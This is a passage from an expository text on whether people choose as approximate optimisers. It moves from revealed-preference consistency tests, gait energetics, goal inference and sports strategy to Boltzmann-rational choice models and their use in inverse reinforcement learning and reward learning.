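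Economists often interpret the shortfall as waste, as if the customer had thrown away two sevenths of the money. A trader could extract the same share with a money pump, by buying the three coffees and one tea for £5 in the second week's market, selling them to the customer for £7 at the first week's prices, and doing the reverse with the other order. The trader would make £4 on sales of £14. But Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, calls the waste interpretation questionable and shows that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still get a better score. The index also depends only on the worst contradiction. If the café customer makes a hundred more purchases without creating a worse one, the index remains at $5/7$, although the supposed waste is now a tiny part of total spending.

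The customer may not have made a mistake. If the first week was cold and the second warm, their preferences may have changed. Crawford and Pless (2026) explain in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* that prices and quantities alone cannot distinguish a person who optimises badly from one who optimises perfectly with changing preferences. They prefer to describe violations as inefficiency because money is observable and preferences are not. This makes violations easier to measure, but the description may still be wrong.

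A high score also does not show that the choices were wise. A shopper who buys two of each item when everything costs £2, and later one of each when everything costs £1, satisfies GARP despite buying more at the higher prices.

### How consistent people turn out to be

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether generosity can be consistent. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner under eight or eleven budgets. The price of giving varied because a token might be worth three points to the student and one to the partner, or the reverse. Each point was worth ten cents. Students gave 20% of their tokens on average when giving the partner one point cost them three, and 32% when it cost them a third of a point.

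Andreoni and Miller found that only 18 students violated any of the revealed-preference axioms they checked, and only three had a consistency index below 0.95. About 23% were perfectly selfish, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. So a single stable objective can describe most of these students' giving, though for most of them it is not pure self-interest. But they were economics students with calculators, making a few similar decisions in one sitting.

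*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used a much broader sample of 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts along a budget line that changed from round to round. The computer then chose one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The average index was 0.881. It was 0.954 in an earlier laboratory study of 93 students and staff at Berkeley, even though those participants faced 50 budgets and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

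Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15–19% more wealth for each one-standard-deviation increase in the score of the person who managed their finances, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. Controlling for further factors such as past income barely changed the result, but it is still a correlation.

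Consistency was also a weak standard in this experiment. Someone who puts every point into the first account gets a perfect score, even when the second account is cheaper and would give a better payoff at the same odds. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts and prices swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so a sensible person's choices should be consistent across both sets. With the mirrored choices included, the average score fell to 0.733.

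If the score measures a general ability, people who score high in an experiment should also score high when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They had two years of each person's meat and vegetable purchases, and gave them 22 decisions much like those in the Dutch experiment. The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers who did three experimental tasks involving risk, sharing and food, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

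This counts against a general ability, but perhaps only weakly, because the supermarket scores are rough. Chen and colleagues combined all kinds of meat into one good and calculated its price from each customer's own purchases. A customer who switches from mince to steak therefore seems to face a higher price for meat. Errors like this would weaken any real correlation.

Crawford and Pless analysed a year of daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households, treating every barcode as a separate good, and got an average index of 0.51. They conclude that households on average waste about half of their everyday spending. Two earlier studies that grouped groceries by month had found 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to having five times as many observations per household.

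The conclusion seems much too strong. A shopper's record contains a price only for what they bought that day, so about 98% of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled the gaps by drawing at random from the other prices recorded for each product, and averaged the index over 1,000 such draws. Some of the contradictions may therefore involve prices that nobody faced. More observations also mean more chances for one contradictory pair of days to determine the whole year's score. A household that bought coffee yesterday may not want any today, but the model only lets it aim for more or less utility on different days, not change which products it wants.

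Crawford and Pless reply that households that reported stress or money worries had better scores, and that an artefact of the data would not be related to people's feelings. This suggests that the index reflects something real about the households, though it could be how they shop rather than how much they waste.

### How often random choices pass

A high score means little if people choosing at random would often get one too. Suppose the café customer picks a random point on each week's budget line. The choices violate GARP only if the customer buys more than $7/3$ coffees in the first week and more than $7/3$ teas in the second. Each happens one time in three, so both happen one time in nine, and random choices satisfy GARP eight times out of nine.

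More budgets make the test harder to pass. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found that 78% violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. They then created artificial students by drawing each decision at random from real students' answers to the same question. Of these, 76% violated the axioms with eight budgets and 86% with eleven, compared with 10% of the real students. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that individual students were generally more consistent than a mixture of different students' answers.

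Adding goods has the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian prove that, with a fixed number of purchases and prices that vary enough, the share of random choosers who satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Shoppers contradict themselves only by spending heavily on goods that are relatively expensive that day, as the café customer did, and random spending across many goods tends to average out. In simulations based on grocery prices in Denver, more than 90% of random choosers passed with ten purchases and nine goods. With fifty purchases, 95% passed once there were twenty goods.

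Even so, the test was not necessarily easy for the Danish households. The random shopper in the proof spreads money thinly over everything in the shop, while a Danish household bought about eight products per trip. Real shopping differs so much from random spending that it is hard to choose a benchmark for it.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference in the Chinese data. Only 6% of simulated customers who spent at random had an index above 0.9, so the actual average of 0.946 looks impressive. But Chen and colleagues also compared customers with simulations that kept each customer's monthly budgets and shuffled the customer's own spending shares between them. By this standard, 77% of people were significantly more consistent than chance in the experiment, but only 23% were in the supermarket. Most customers' supermarket scores could have come from fairly steady habits, whether or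 not they responded to prices.

### Consistency without calculation

Even a perfect score would not show that someone calculates utilities. Suppose another café customer always spends half the money on coffee and half on tea. With £7, and allowing part cups, the customer buys 1.75 coffees and 3.5 teas at the first week's prices, and the reverse the following week. Each order would have cost £8.75 in the other week, more than the £7 available, so the choices are consistent. Although the customer only has to divide the money by two, this rule satisfies GARP at any prices, because it always gives the same answer as maximising the number of coffees multiplied by the number of teas.

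Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may adopt simple rules because a problem is complicated, and that those rules may not reveal their true preferences. Chen and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people whose choices look like utility maximisation often rely on such rules. The students who always equalised payoffs may have cared about equality, or may just have found equalising an easy way to finish the task.

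We could distinguish the rule from the utility function by changing something other than prices or income. Suppose the café limits each customer to two coffees in the second week, when coffee costs £1 and tea £2. Someone who maximises coffees times teas buys two coffees and spends the remaining £5 on tea. Someone who follows the rule may still spend £3.50 on tea and leave with £1.50 unspent.

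## Evidence that people optimise: walking, reading goals and skilled play

The limit on coffees is one example of a general method, in which researchers change which action is best and see whether people's behaviour changes with it. They can apply this method precisely to walking, because they can calculate a person's energy use from the gases the person breathes in and out.

### Walking

People can walk at a given speed by taking many short steps or fewer long ones. Researchers test which uses the least energy by asking people to match their steps to a metronome and measuring their energy use at each tempo. McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025), in *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, review nearly a century of such work and report that on level ground, people's usual step frequency, length and width use close to the least energy.

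People may walk efficiently without looking for the gait that uses the least energy. Human bodies may have evolved so that a comfortable gait uses little energy, or years of practice may have made it efficient. Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which quantity to treat as the one people minimise. The speed that uses the least energy per metre is higher if we include the energy the body would burn at rest than if we leave it out. Some studies find that people prefer the higher speed and others the lower one, so a fairly wide range of speeds could count as optimal.

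*Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) avoided these problems by changing which step frequency used the least energy. Volunteers walked on a treadmill at a fixed speed, wearing a light robotic exoskeleton whose motors resisted the movement of their knees. On one day the resistance grew as people took more steps per minute, which moved the optimum below their usual step frequency, and on another day it grew as they took fewer, which moved the optimum above it. The experimenters chose the settings so that the step frequency that used the least energy was not the one with the least resistance, which let them tell whether people were saving energy or just avoiding the push of the motors.

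With the motors off, the volunteers settled at about 1.8 steps a second. The experimenters then turned the motors on and let them walk for 12 minutes. On average they did not change their step frequency, although a small change would have saved energy. For the next 15 minutes the experimenters made them try a wide range of step frequencies, some of their own choosing and some set by a metronome. When the volunteers could walk as they liked again, they moved towards the new optimum at once. They settled at a step frequency 5.7% lower than before in the first condition and 6.9% higher in the second, which reduced their energy use by 8.1% and 4.0% respectively. Stepping 5% faster or slower than these new frequencies would not have saved any more energy.

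The metronome sometimes kept people at a tempo where the motors hardly resisted them. When it stopped, they returned within seconds to the step frequency that used the least energy, even though the motors resisted them more there. The body's known sensors of energy use are probably too slow to explain this, so Selinger and colleagues infer that people had learned to predict which gait would use the least energy. The prediction could also be out of date. After the experimenters turned the motors off, people kept their new step frequency for several minutes, although the old one now used less energy again.

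This is much better evidence than finding a cost that an old habit happens to minimise, since some cost will fit almost any habit. De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) point out in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* that data used to infer a cost cannot also test whether people minimise it. Selinger and colleagues named the cost in advance, so their prediction could have failed. Anyone who thinks the walkers were seeking stability or comfort instead has to explain why either goal would have changed their steps in both directions, and by about the right amount.

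In the first 12 minutes, the walkers may never have come across a gait that used noticeably less energy, because a person's step frequency normally varies by only about 1%. Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, tested whether people would adapt on their own if small changes in step frequency saved more energy. They used cables to pull 11 people forwards or backwards at the waist, depending on their step frequency. In the steepest of three conditions, the natural variation in a person's steps changed their energy use by about 10%. People still didn't adapt until a metronome had led them to a step frequency that used less energy, after which they saved 4.8% on average. Like some of the London commuters, the walkers found a better option only once something had made them try it, and until then the assumption that they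 optimise gives the wrong prediction.

The finding has held up fairly well on treadmills. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment by another group in which lopsided steps took the least energy, and people began to limp. The evidence is less clear when people walk over ground, where speed and terrain also vary. Energy use also explains why people walk part of the way and run the rest when they have too little time to walk a distance but more than they need to run it. This takes less energy than keeping to a steady speed in between.

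People don't always move in the way that uses the least energy. Cyclists choose to pedal about twice as fast as would be most economical, though this uses only about 5% more energy. People walking downhill use less energy if someone tells them to relax, so they probably use some extra energy to feel stable. McAllister and colleagues conclude that saving energy is a primary objective, but that people balance it against speed, stability and avoiding pain.

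### Muscles

Step frequency is a single number that people can change on request. The body also has to control how hard each muscle tenses, and the evidence that it does this optimally is much weaker.

De Rugy and colleagues asked volunteers to move a cursor to targets by pushing with a wrist that was held still. Electrodes recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and software used the recordings to move the cursor. The experimenters then "cut" a muscle by making the software ignore it. Anyone trying to save effort would stop tensing a muscle that did nothing, but in the six people who took this test, the muscle's activity nearly tripled. They had learned to hit the targets by pushing harder and in a different direction, using the same combination of muscles as before, including the useless one. They were still doing so after 768 attempts, about an hour and a half.

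The ignored muscle still worked and felt normal, so perhaps the body had no reason to stop using it. To rule this out, de Rugy and colleagues temporarily weakened a real muscle by stimulating it electrically while forcibly stretching it. A model that minimised effort predicted that people would increase the muscle's activity by 17% to compensate, but they increased it by 80%.

These results may be compatible with the walking experiments. The walkers also kept to their old habit until the experimenters made them try something else, and nobody made the wrist volunteers try leaving a muscle out. De Rugy and colleagues reply that the volunteers had practised pushing in every direction and so had all the information they needed. They think people learn muscle combinations that are good enough and then reuse them. An hour or two is a short time to replace lifelong habits, though it was long enough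 for people to learn the task.

Borzelli, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*, checked whether ordinary muscle activity minimises effort in the first place. They recorded 17 arm and shoulder muscles while people pressed in 32 directions with their forearm held still. If $m_i$ is the activity of muscle $i$, $f$ is the required force and $H$ is a matrix that converts activity into force, then the pattern with the least effort solves

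$$\min_m \sum_i m_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Hm=f.$$

This pattern explained an average of 2% of the variation in the recorded activity across the eight people whose data Borzelli and colleagues analysed. The figure rose to 65% when they assumed that people control six or seven fixed groups of muscles and minimise the effort of using those groups. So people may minimise effort within a small set of ready-made combinations. Even then, they did not minimise it very well, because suitable mixtures of the same groups could reproduce 95% of the variation.

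People also tensed opposing muscles against each other more than the task required. Koelewijn and Van Den Bogert (2022), in *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty*, show that this can save effort. They simulated a pendulum that two muscles had to keep upright against random pushes. The solution with the least effort kept both muscles slightly tense, even when the task could be done without this, because a stiffer joint needs fewer corrections. In a model without random disturbances, the same tension would look like wasted effort. This might explain some of the simple model's failure, but it is hard to see how it explains tensing a muscle that has no effect on the cursor.

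Researchers also disagree about what people would be minimising. Faity, Mottet and colleagues (2021), in *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, list mechanical cost, muscular effort, metabolic energy and comfort among the proposals, and suggest adding how close a joint is to its maximum strength. They found that people lean and twist their trunk much more when reaching for a target with a heavy dumbbell than with an empty hand, which takes some load off the shoulder.

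Researchers sometimes add a term to the assumed objective after a simpler one has failed. People on a treadmill whose two belts move at different speeds gradually even out their steps. *Evidence of Energetic Optimization during Adaptation Differs* reports that, contrary to its hypothesis, equal steps don't use the least metabolic energy, though they do minimise a combination of metabolic energy and the mechanics of the legs. That combination may be the true objective, but it needs a new test like the one Selinger and colleagues ran. Mulla and Keir (2023) explain in *Neuromuscular control* that a model with several objectives rarely has one best solution. The best solution depends on how much weight each objective gets, so more movements will count as optimal.

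### Reading other people's goals

People also expect others to move efficiently, and use this to work out what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a model that gives numerical predictions. The model starts with a planner that usually, but not always, takes the shortest path to its goal. It then works backwards from the path to the goal using Bayes' rule:

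$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

The first term on the right is how likely someone with that goal would be to move this way. The second is how likely the goal was before they moved.

Suppose a circle on a screen could be heading for A, B or C, all equally likely at first. There is a wall in the way, and the shortest route to B is through a gap in it. If the circle is going to A or C, it has an 80% chance of going round the wall, but if it is going to B the chance is only 20%. When we see it go round, the probability of B falls to $0.2/(0.8+0.2+0.8)$, or 11%, and A and C rise to 44% each. If the wall had no gap, we would learn much less about B from seeing the circle go round.

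Baker and colleagues showed animations like this to 16 people and asked how likely each goal was at various points along the path. People did lower their ratings for B when the circle didn't go through the gap. A version of the model in which the circle's goal occasionally changes correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. A version with one fixed goal correlated at only 0.82, because it had to treat every change of direction as a random error.

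A simple rule, that the goal is probably whatever the circle has just moved towards, reached 0.96. In most animations the rule and the full model gave nearly the same answer. They differed mainly when the latest step fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. In those cases people took the whole path into account, as the full model did. This is good evidence that people do more than follow the rule, but it comes from a small share of the animations. The experimenters had also told people that the circles were intelligent aliens heading for a goal, which encouraged them to look for a purpose.

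Nobody can give such instructions to a baby. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested a theory called the naive utility calculus, which holds that we understand other people by assuming that they maximise reward minus cost. They showed infants a cartoon character that would jump a low barrier to reach a square but refused a medium one. The same character would jump a medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused a high one. If $R$ is the reward and $C$ the cost of a jump, a character that maximises $R-C$ must have

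$$C_{\text{low}}<R_{\text{square}}<C_{\text{medium}}<R_{\text{triangle}}<C_{\text{high}},$$

so it values the triangle more. It had accepted and refused each of them equally often, so the infants could not learn this by counting.

The infants then saw the character choose between the two shapes with no barrier in the way. Across three experiments with 80 infants, the infants looked for an average of 27 seconds when the character chose the square and 22 seconds when it chose the triangle. Psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. The result was similar when Liu and colleagues replaced the barriers with ramps or gaps, so the infants were probably responding to effort in general, not just height or distance. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), by the age of five children work out what people believe and want by assuming that people plan their actions to maximise utility.

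These experiments show that people model others as approximate optimisers, but not that people are approximate optimisers. Baker and Liu measured only the observers' behaviour, and the experimenters had drawn the movements that the observers watched. The observers' model of other people could be wrong, as some intuitive theories of physics are. Many adults, for example, think that a ball dropped by someone who is running will fall straight down.

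We might still expect people to drop a theory of how others behave if it kept failing. That is some reason to trust the assumption for everyday actions such as crossing a room, where the walking experiments suggest that people are efficient, but less reason to trust it for choosing a pension, where nobody sees the result for decades.

### Penalties, serves and fourth downs

In sport, researchers know the objective, because the players are trying to win. A footballer taking a penalty must choose a side before seeing which way the goalkeeper will dive, and a kicker who always chose the same side would be easy to stop. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, the kicker's best strategy is therefore to choose at random, with probabilities set so that the goalkeeper can't gain by favouring one side.

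The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches. A kicker's natural side is the one that is easier to hit hard, which is the left for a right-footed player. The percentage of penalties scored depended on both players' choices:

| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
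|---|---|---|
| Kick to natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

If the kicker chooses the natural side with probability $p$, the goalkeeper does equally well on either side when

$$69.9p+95.0(1-p)=92.9p+58.3(1-p),$$

which gives $p=61.5\%$. Kickers actually chose that side 60.0% of the time. The same calculation for goalkeepers predicts 58.0%, and the actual figure was 57.7%.

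The theory also predicts that each kicker will score equally often on both sides, since otherwise the kicker could score more by using the better side more often, and that nobody can predict the next kick from the previous ones. Palacios-Huerta found that both predictions held for most of the 42 kickers and goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties. This is a lenient test for any one player. With 30 kicks split 18 to 12 and a scoring rate of 80%, chance alone produces a typical difference of about 15 percentage points between the two sides. A kicker could therefore favour the worse side for years without failing the test.

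Tennis provides many more observations. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, analysed ten matches between top players and found that servers won about as often when serving to the left as to the right. But the servers switched sides too often for their choices to be random, as most people do when they try to invent a random sequence. Wooders, Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page later analysed nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions and women's somewhat less close, and higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

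Experts can get very close to the optimum at a task they have practised thousands of times against opponents who punish mistakes. They can do this without calculating, since a tennis server who gradually uses the more successful side more often will end up roughly at the optimum. The skill may also be narrow. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010) asked professional footballers, poker players and bridge players to play simple laboratory games that called for the same kind of mixing, and none of the groups played close to what the theory predicts. An earlier experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had found that footballers did, so it remains unsettled whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar games.

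Professionals can also be wrong for a long time about decisions that matter. An American football team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick or try again, but if it tries and fails, the opponents get the ball on the spot. Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line. A kick is almost certain to earn three points, while an attempt at a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven and earns seven, so both are worth about three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents with the ball near their own goal line, a much worse position than they would have after a successful kick, so the team should go for the touchdown.

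In *Do Firms Maximize?*, the economist David Romer (2006) used three seasons of professional American football games to estimate the value of kicking and of making another attempt on fourth down. When the estimates favoured another attempt, teams kicked about nine times in ten. Romer estimated that these choices lost a team roughly one win every three seasons. Teams in this league spend heavily to win and dismiss coaches who lose, so the result is hard to reconcile with Friedman's argument that competition eliminates those who don't maximise.

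Perhaps the coaches were maximising something else. Fans and owners may blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a cautious kick, so kicking could be the best way to keep the job. Or the coaches may have misjudged the odds. We cannot tell which from their decisions alone. Teams have since become much more willing to go for it, which suggests that at least some of the caution was a mistake, although gambles also became easier to defend once analysts had publicised the numbers.

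Opponents had little way of exploiting a cautious coach, whereas a goalkeeper who notices that a penalty kicker favours one side can dive that way next time. When a coach chose to kick too often, the other team just got the ball back, and its own coach was probably making the same mistake.

### The argument from evolution

A more general argument for expecting people to optimise is that natural selection does. Animals that waste energy, choose bad food or miss chances to mate leave fewer descendants, so over many generations the survivors should behave as if they were choosing well. Walking is a good example, and McAllister and colleagues cite evidence that it is energy-efficient partly because of how the body and nervous system evolved.

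But if selection maximises anything, it is reproduction, which is not what most people want. People use contraception, adopt children and join celibate religious orders. Selection gave them desires for sex, company, sweet food and rest, which used to lead to more descendants, and they pursue these even where they no longer have that effect. Selection also works only on the variants that arise, and the environment may change faster than a species can adapt. McAllister and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the cyclists. Muscle activity may be a good guide to energy use in walking, which people evolved to do, but a poor guide in cycling.

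The argument is therefore some reason to expect competent behaviour in situations like those our ancestors faced, but it is little help in working out what a person is trying to achieve. For example, many people use treadmills to burn energy. At a given speed they would burn more by taking awkwardly short or long steps, but they will probably settle into the step frequency that burns the least.

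## Adding random error: the standard model of near-optimal choice

People often come close to the best choice, but they miss it too often for a model that allows no error. If we assume that a commuter always takes the better route, one trip by the worse route contradicts what we had inferred about their goals. To calculate what approximate optimisers will do, we have to specify how often they will choose something other than the best option.

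We could suppose that people choose the best option nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random. But then a driver would be as likely to take a route that is an hour too long as one that is a minute too long. The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in statistical mechanics, makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the probability of choosing it is

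$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta V(b))},$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The number $\beta$ (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person chooses the better option.

Suppose three options have values of 2, 1 and 0, and beta is 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other values of beta give these results:

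| Beta | Value 2 | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When beta is zero, the person chooses at random. As beta grows without limit, the probability that they take the best option approaches one. Only differences in value matter, so values of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

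When a choice is one step in a longer task, its value has to include what happens afterwards. Turning towards the bridge is a good move only if the bridge is open. AI researchers call the combined value of an action and everything that follows it a Q-value, and use Q-values in place of $V$ in the formula.

### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative chances of choosing two options should not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner is twice as likely to order soup as salad, that should remain true when the restaurant adds a pie to the menu. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. It implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight.

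To get exponentials, we must also assume that the relative chances of two options depend only on the difference between their values. In the example with beta at 1, the best option is 2.72 times as likely as the middle one, which is 2.72 times as likely as the worst, so the best must be $2.72^2$, or 7.39, times as likely as the worst. The odds must therefore multiply when the differences in value add, and if better options are always more likely, only an exponential has this property.

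The economist Daniel McFadden, whose forecast for the BART railway used this formula, derived it without assuming that people make mistakes. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains that psychologists such as Luce treated choice itself as random. McFadden assumed instead that people always choose what they like best, but that the analyst doesn't know everything that affects their choice. Each option's utility then has a part the analyst knows and a part that looks like random noise.

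Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows how the formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. Let $\mu_j$ be the known part of option $j$'s utility and $\sigma$ the spread of the noise. The probability that option $k$'s utility is below $u$ is then $\exp(-e^{-(u-\mu_k)/\sigma})$. To find the chance that option $j$ is the best, we multiply the probability density of its having utility $u$ by the probability that every other option is below $u$, and add up over all $u$. Writing $t$ for $e^{-u/\sigma}$, this becomes

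$$P(j)=\int_0^\infty e^{\mu_j/\sigma}\exp\Big(-t\sum_k e^{\mu_k/\sigma}\Big)\,dt=\frac{e^{\mu_j/\sigma}}{\sum_k e^{\mu_k/\sigma}},$$

which is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1/\sigma$.

On this account, a low beta means that the analyst is missing a lot of information, not that the person is careless. The randomness may come from differences between people. McFadden explained in Access that tastes vary across a population, so a probability of 0.67 can mean that two thirds of people would choose the option every time.

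A third derivation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose all we know about someone's choices is how good they are on average. The Boltzmann formula gives the most spread-out probabilities that match this average, so it adds no other assumption about which mistakes the person makes. It also gives the probabilities $p_a$ that maximise

$$\sum_a p_aV(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a\ln p_a,$$

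the average value plus a bonus for spread. With values of 2, 1 and 0 and beta at 1, always taking the best option scores 2 and choosing at random scores 2.10, but the Boltzmann probabilities score 2.41. Some researchers interpret the bonus as the effort a person saves by not working out which option is best.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, argues that such a bonus can be compatible with expected utility theory if the independence axiom applies only to chance events in the world, such as whether the bridge is jammed, and different axioms apply to the agent's own choices. The bonus seems incompatible with the theory when the independence axiom also covers those choices, because the axiom implies that a gamble is worth only the average of its outcomes, which here is 1.58, not 2.41.

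Those axioms require that better options be more likely to be chosen, and that improving an option never make the whole set worth less. They also include two forms of independence of irrelevant alternatives. One is much like Luce's. The other, which Pitis describes as new and strong, requires that an option's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Pitis proves that with three or more options, only the Boltzmann formula and its bonus satisfy these axioms. On this view, the bonus is the value of being able to choose for oneself.

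Many derivations lead to the same formula, which Pitis takes as evidence that it is important. But several of them assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so they would all fail if that assumption were false. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for designing artificial agents, whereas Luce was trying to describe people, and a design standard doesn't show whether people satisfy the axioms.

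### Working back from choices to a reward

The formula gives the probability of each choice if we know what someone wants, and Bayes' rule lets us infer what they want from their choices. The commuter can pay £3 to cross the bridge in 25 minutes or spend 35 minutes on the free ring road. Each minute of travel lowers utility by one unit, and we think the commuter is equally likely to value an hour at £30 or at £15. At £30, the £3 toll lowers utility by 6 units, so the bridge is better by 4. At £15, the toll lowers it by 12 units, so the bridge is worse by 2. We assume beta is 0.25 and watch the commuter take the bridge four times and then the ring road once.

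| | Hour worth £30 | Hour worth £15 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of bridge minus value of ring road | 4 | −2 |
| Chance of taking the bridge on any day | 73% | 38% |
| Chance of the five observed trips | 7.7% | 1.3% |

We multiply the chances of the individual trips to get the chance of all five. Since we began with even odds, the probability that the commuter values an hour at £30 is now $7.7/(7.7+1.3)$, or 86%. If we had assumed that the commuter never makes a mistake, the trip by ring road would have ruled out £30 and the trips by bridge would have ruled out £15.

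Inverse reinforcement learning does the same with many possible reward functions and longer sequences of actions. For a candidate reward function $R$,

$$P(R\mid\text{behaviour})\propto P(R)\prod_t\frac{\exp(\beta Q_R(s_t,a_t))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta Q_R(s_t,b))}.$$

The Q-values depend on $R$, so the computer has to recalculate how good each action would be for every reward function it considers. This usually takes most of the computation.

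The answer also depends on beta. If we had set it at 1 in the example, the same five trips would have made us 99% sure of £30. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most Bayesian methods like this need the designer to choose beta in advance. Its experiments, set in small grid worlds, used simulated experts whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal, and tried a range of assumed betas on each expert. Assuming slightly too little rationality seemed to do less harm than assuming too much. This makes sense, because an observer who sets beta too high will treat a slip as strong evidence of a preference.

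Researchers also use the formula for other kinds of evidence. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a person can demonstrate a task, compare two attempts, correct a robot's movement or switch the robot off, and the method treats each of these as a noisy choice. For example, someone who switches the robot off has chosen the interrupted movement over the one the robot would have completed. People may give some kinds of feedback more reliably than others, so *MAVRL* (2026) simulates demonstrations and comparisons with separate betas.

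Comparisons matter most in practice, because developers use them to train language models. If a reward function $r$ gives two answers scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_1-r_2))}.$$

With beta at 1, a person prefers the better answer 73% of the time if it scores one point more and 95% if it scores three points more. Developers adjust the reward function to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. Pitis notes that with only two options, independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't imply the exponential form, because there is no third option to ignore. Luce's argument therefore doesn't establish the formula here, though it may still be a good approximation.

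### The red bus and the blue bus

Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when some options are nearly the same. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The company then adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. Commuters don't care about the colour, so the two buses are equally popular. The formula also keeps the ratio of drivers to blue bus passengers at one to one, so it predicts that the share of drivers will fall from a half to a third, with another third on each bus. But we would expect half of commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus.

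Betancourt points out that the formula's prediction could be reasonable if the second bus meant shorter waits or more seats. The prediction is wrong only if the second bus offers nothing new, but the formula gives the same answer in both cases.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Pitis imagines a model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the other answer 9%. Pitis also cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models trained on comparisons can rank answers wrongly when one kind of answer has many near-duplicates.

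McFadden's solution, called nested logit, groups similar options together. The commuter first chooses between car and bus, then between the two buses. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, works out the value of the pair of buses. If each bus alone is worth $V$ and $\beta_b$ is the beta for choosing between them, the pair is worth

$$\frac{1}{\beta_b}\ln\left(e^{\beta_bV}+e^{\beta_bV}\right)=V+\frac{\ln 2}{\beta_b}.$$

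Let $\beta$ be the parameter for choosing between car and bus. If $\beta = \beta_b$, two thirds of people take the buses, as before. If $\beta = \beta_b/2$, 59% do, and as $\beta_b$ grows relative to $\beta$, the share approaches the sensible 50%.

The analyst still has to decide which options belong together. Betancourt adds that data from a single set of options cannot show how people substitute one option for another. We would have to observe what commuters choose both when the red bus is available and when it isn't.

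Grouping is harder when the options are movements, because there are endless slightly different ways to walk round a table. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing each route's exponential by a measure of how many similar routes there are. They tested this on people choosing a path round an obstacle on a screen. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants had one path on the left and three similar ones on the right, and 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann formula predicted 23% and the new model predicted 47.5%.

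Only 37 people faced the second set of paths, so the 41% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The result is evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but is too imprecise to confirm the new one. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three paths on the right.

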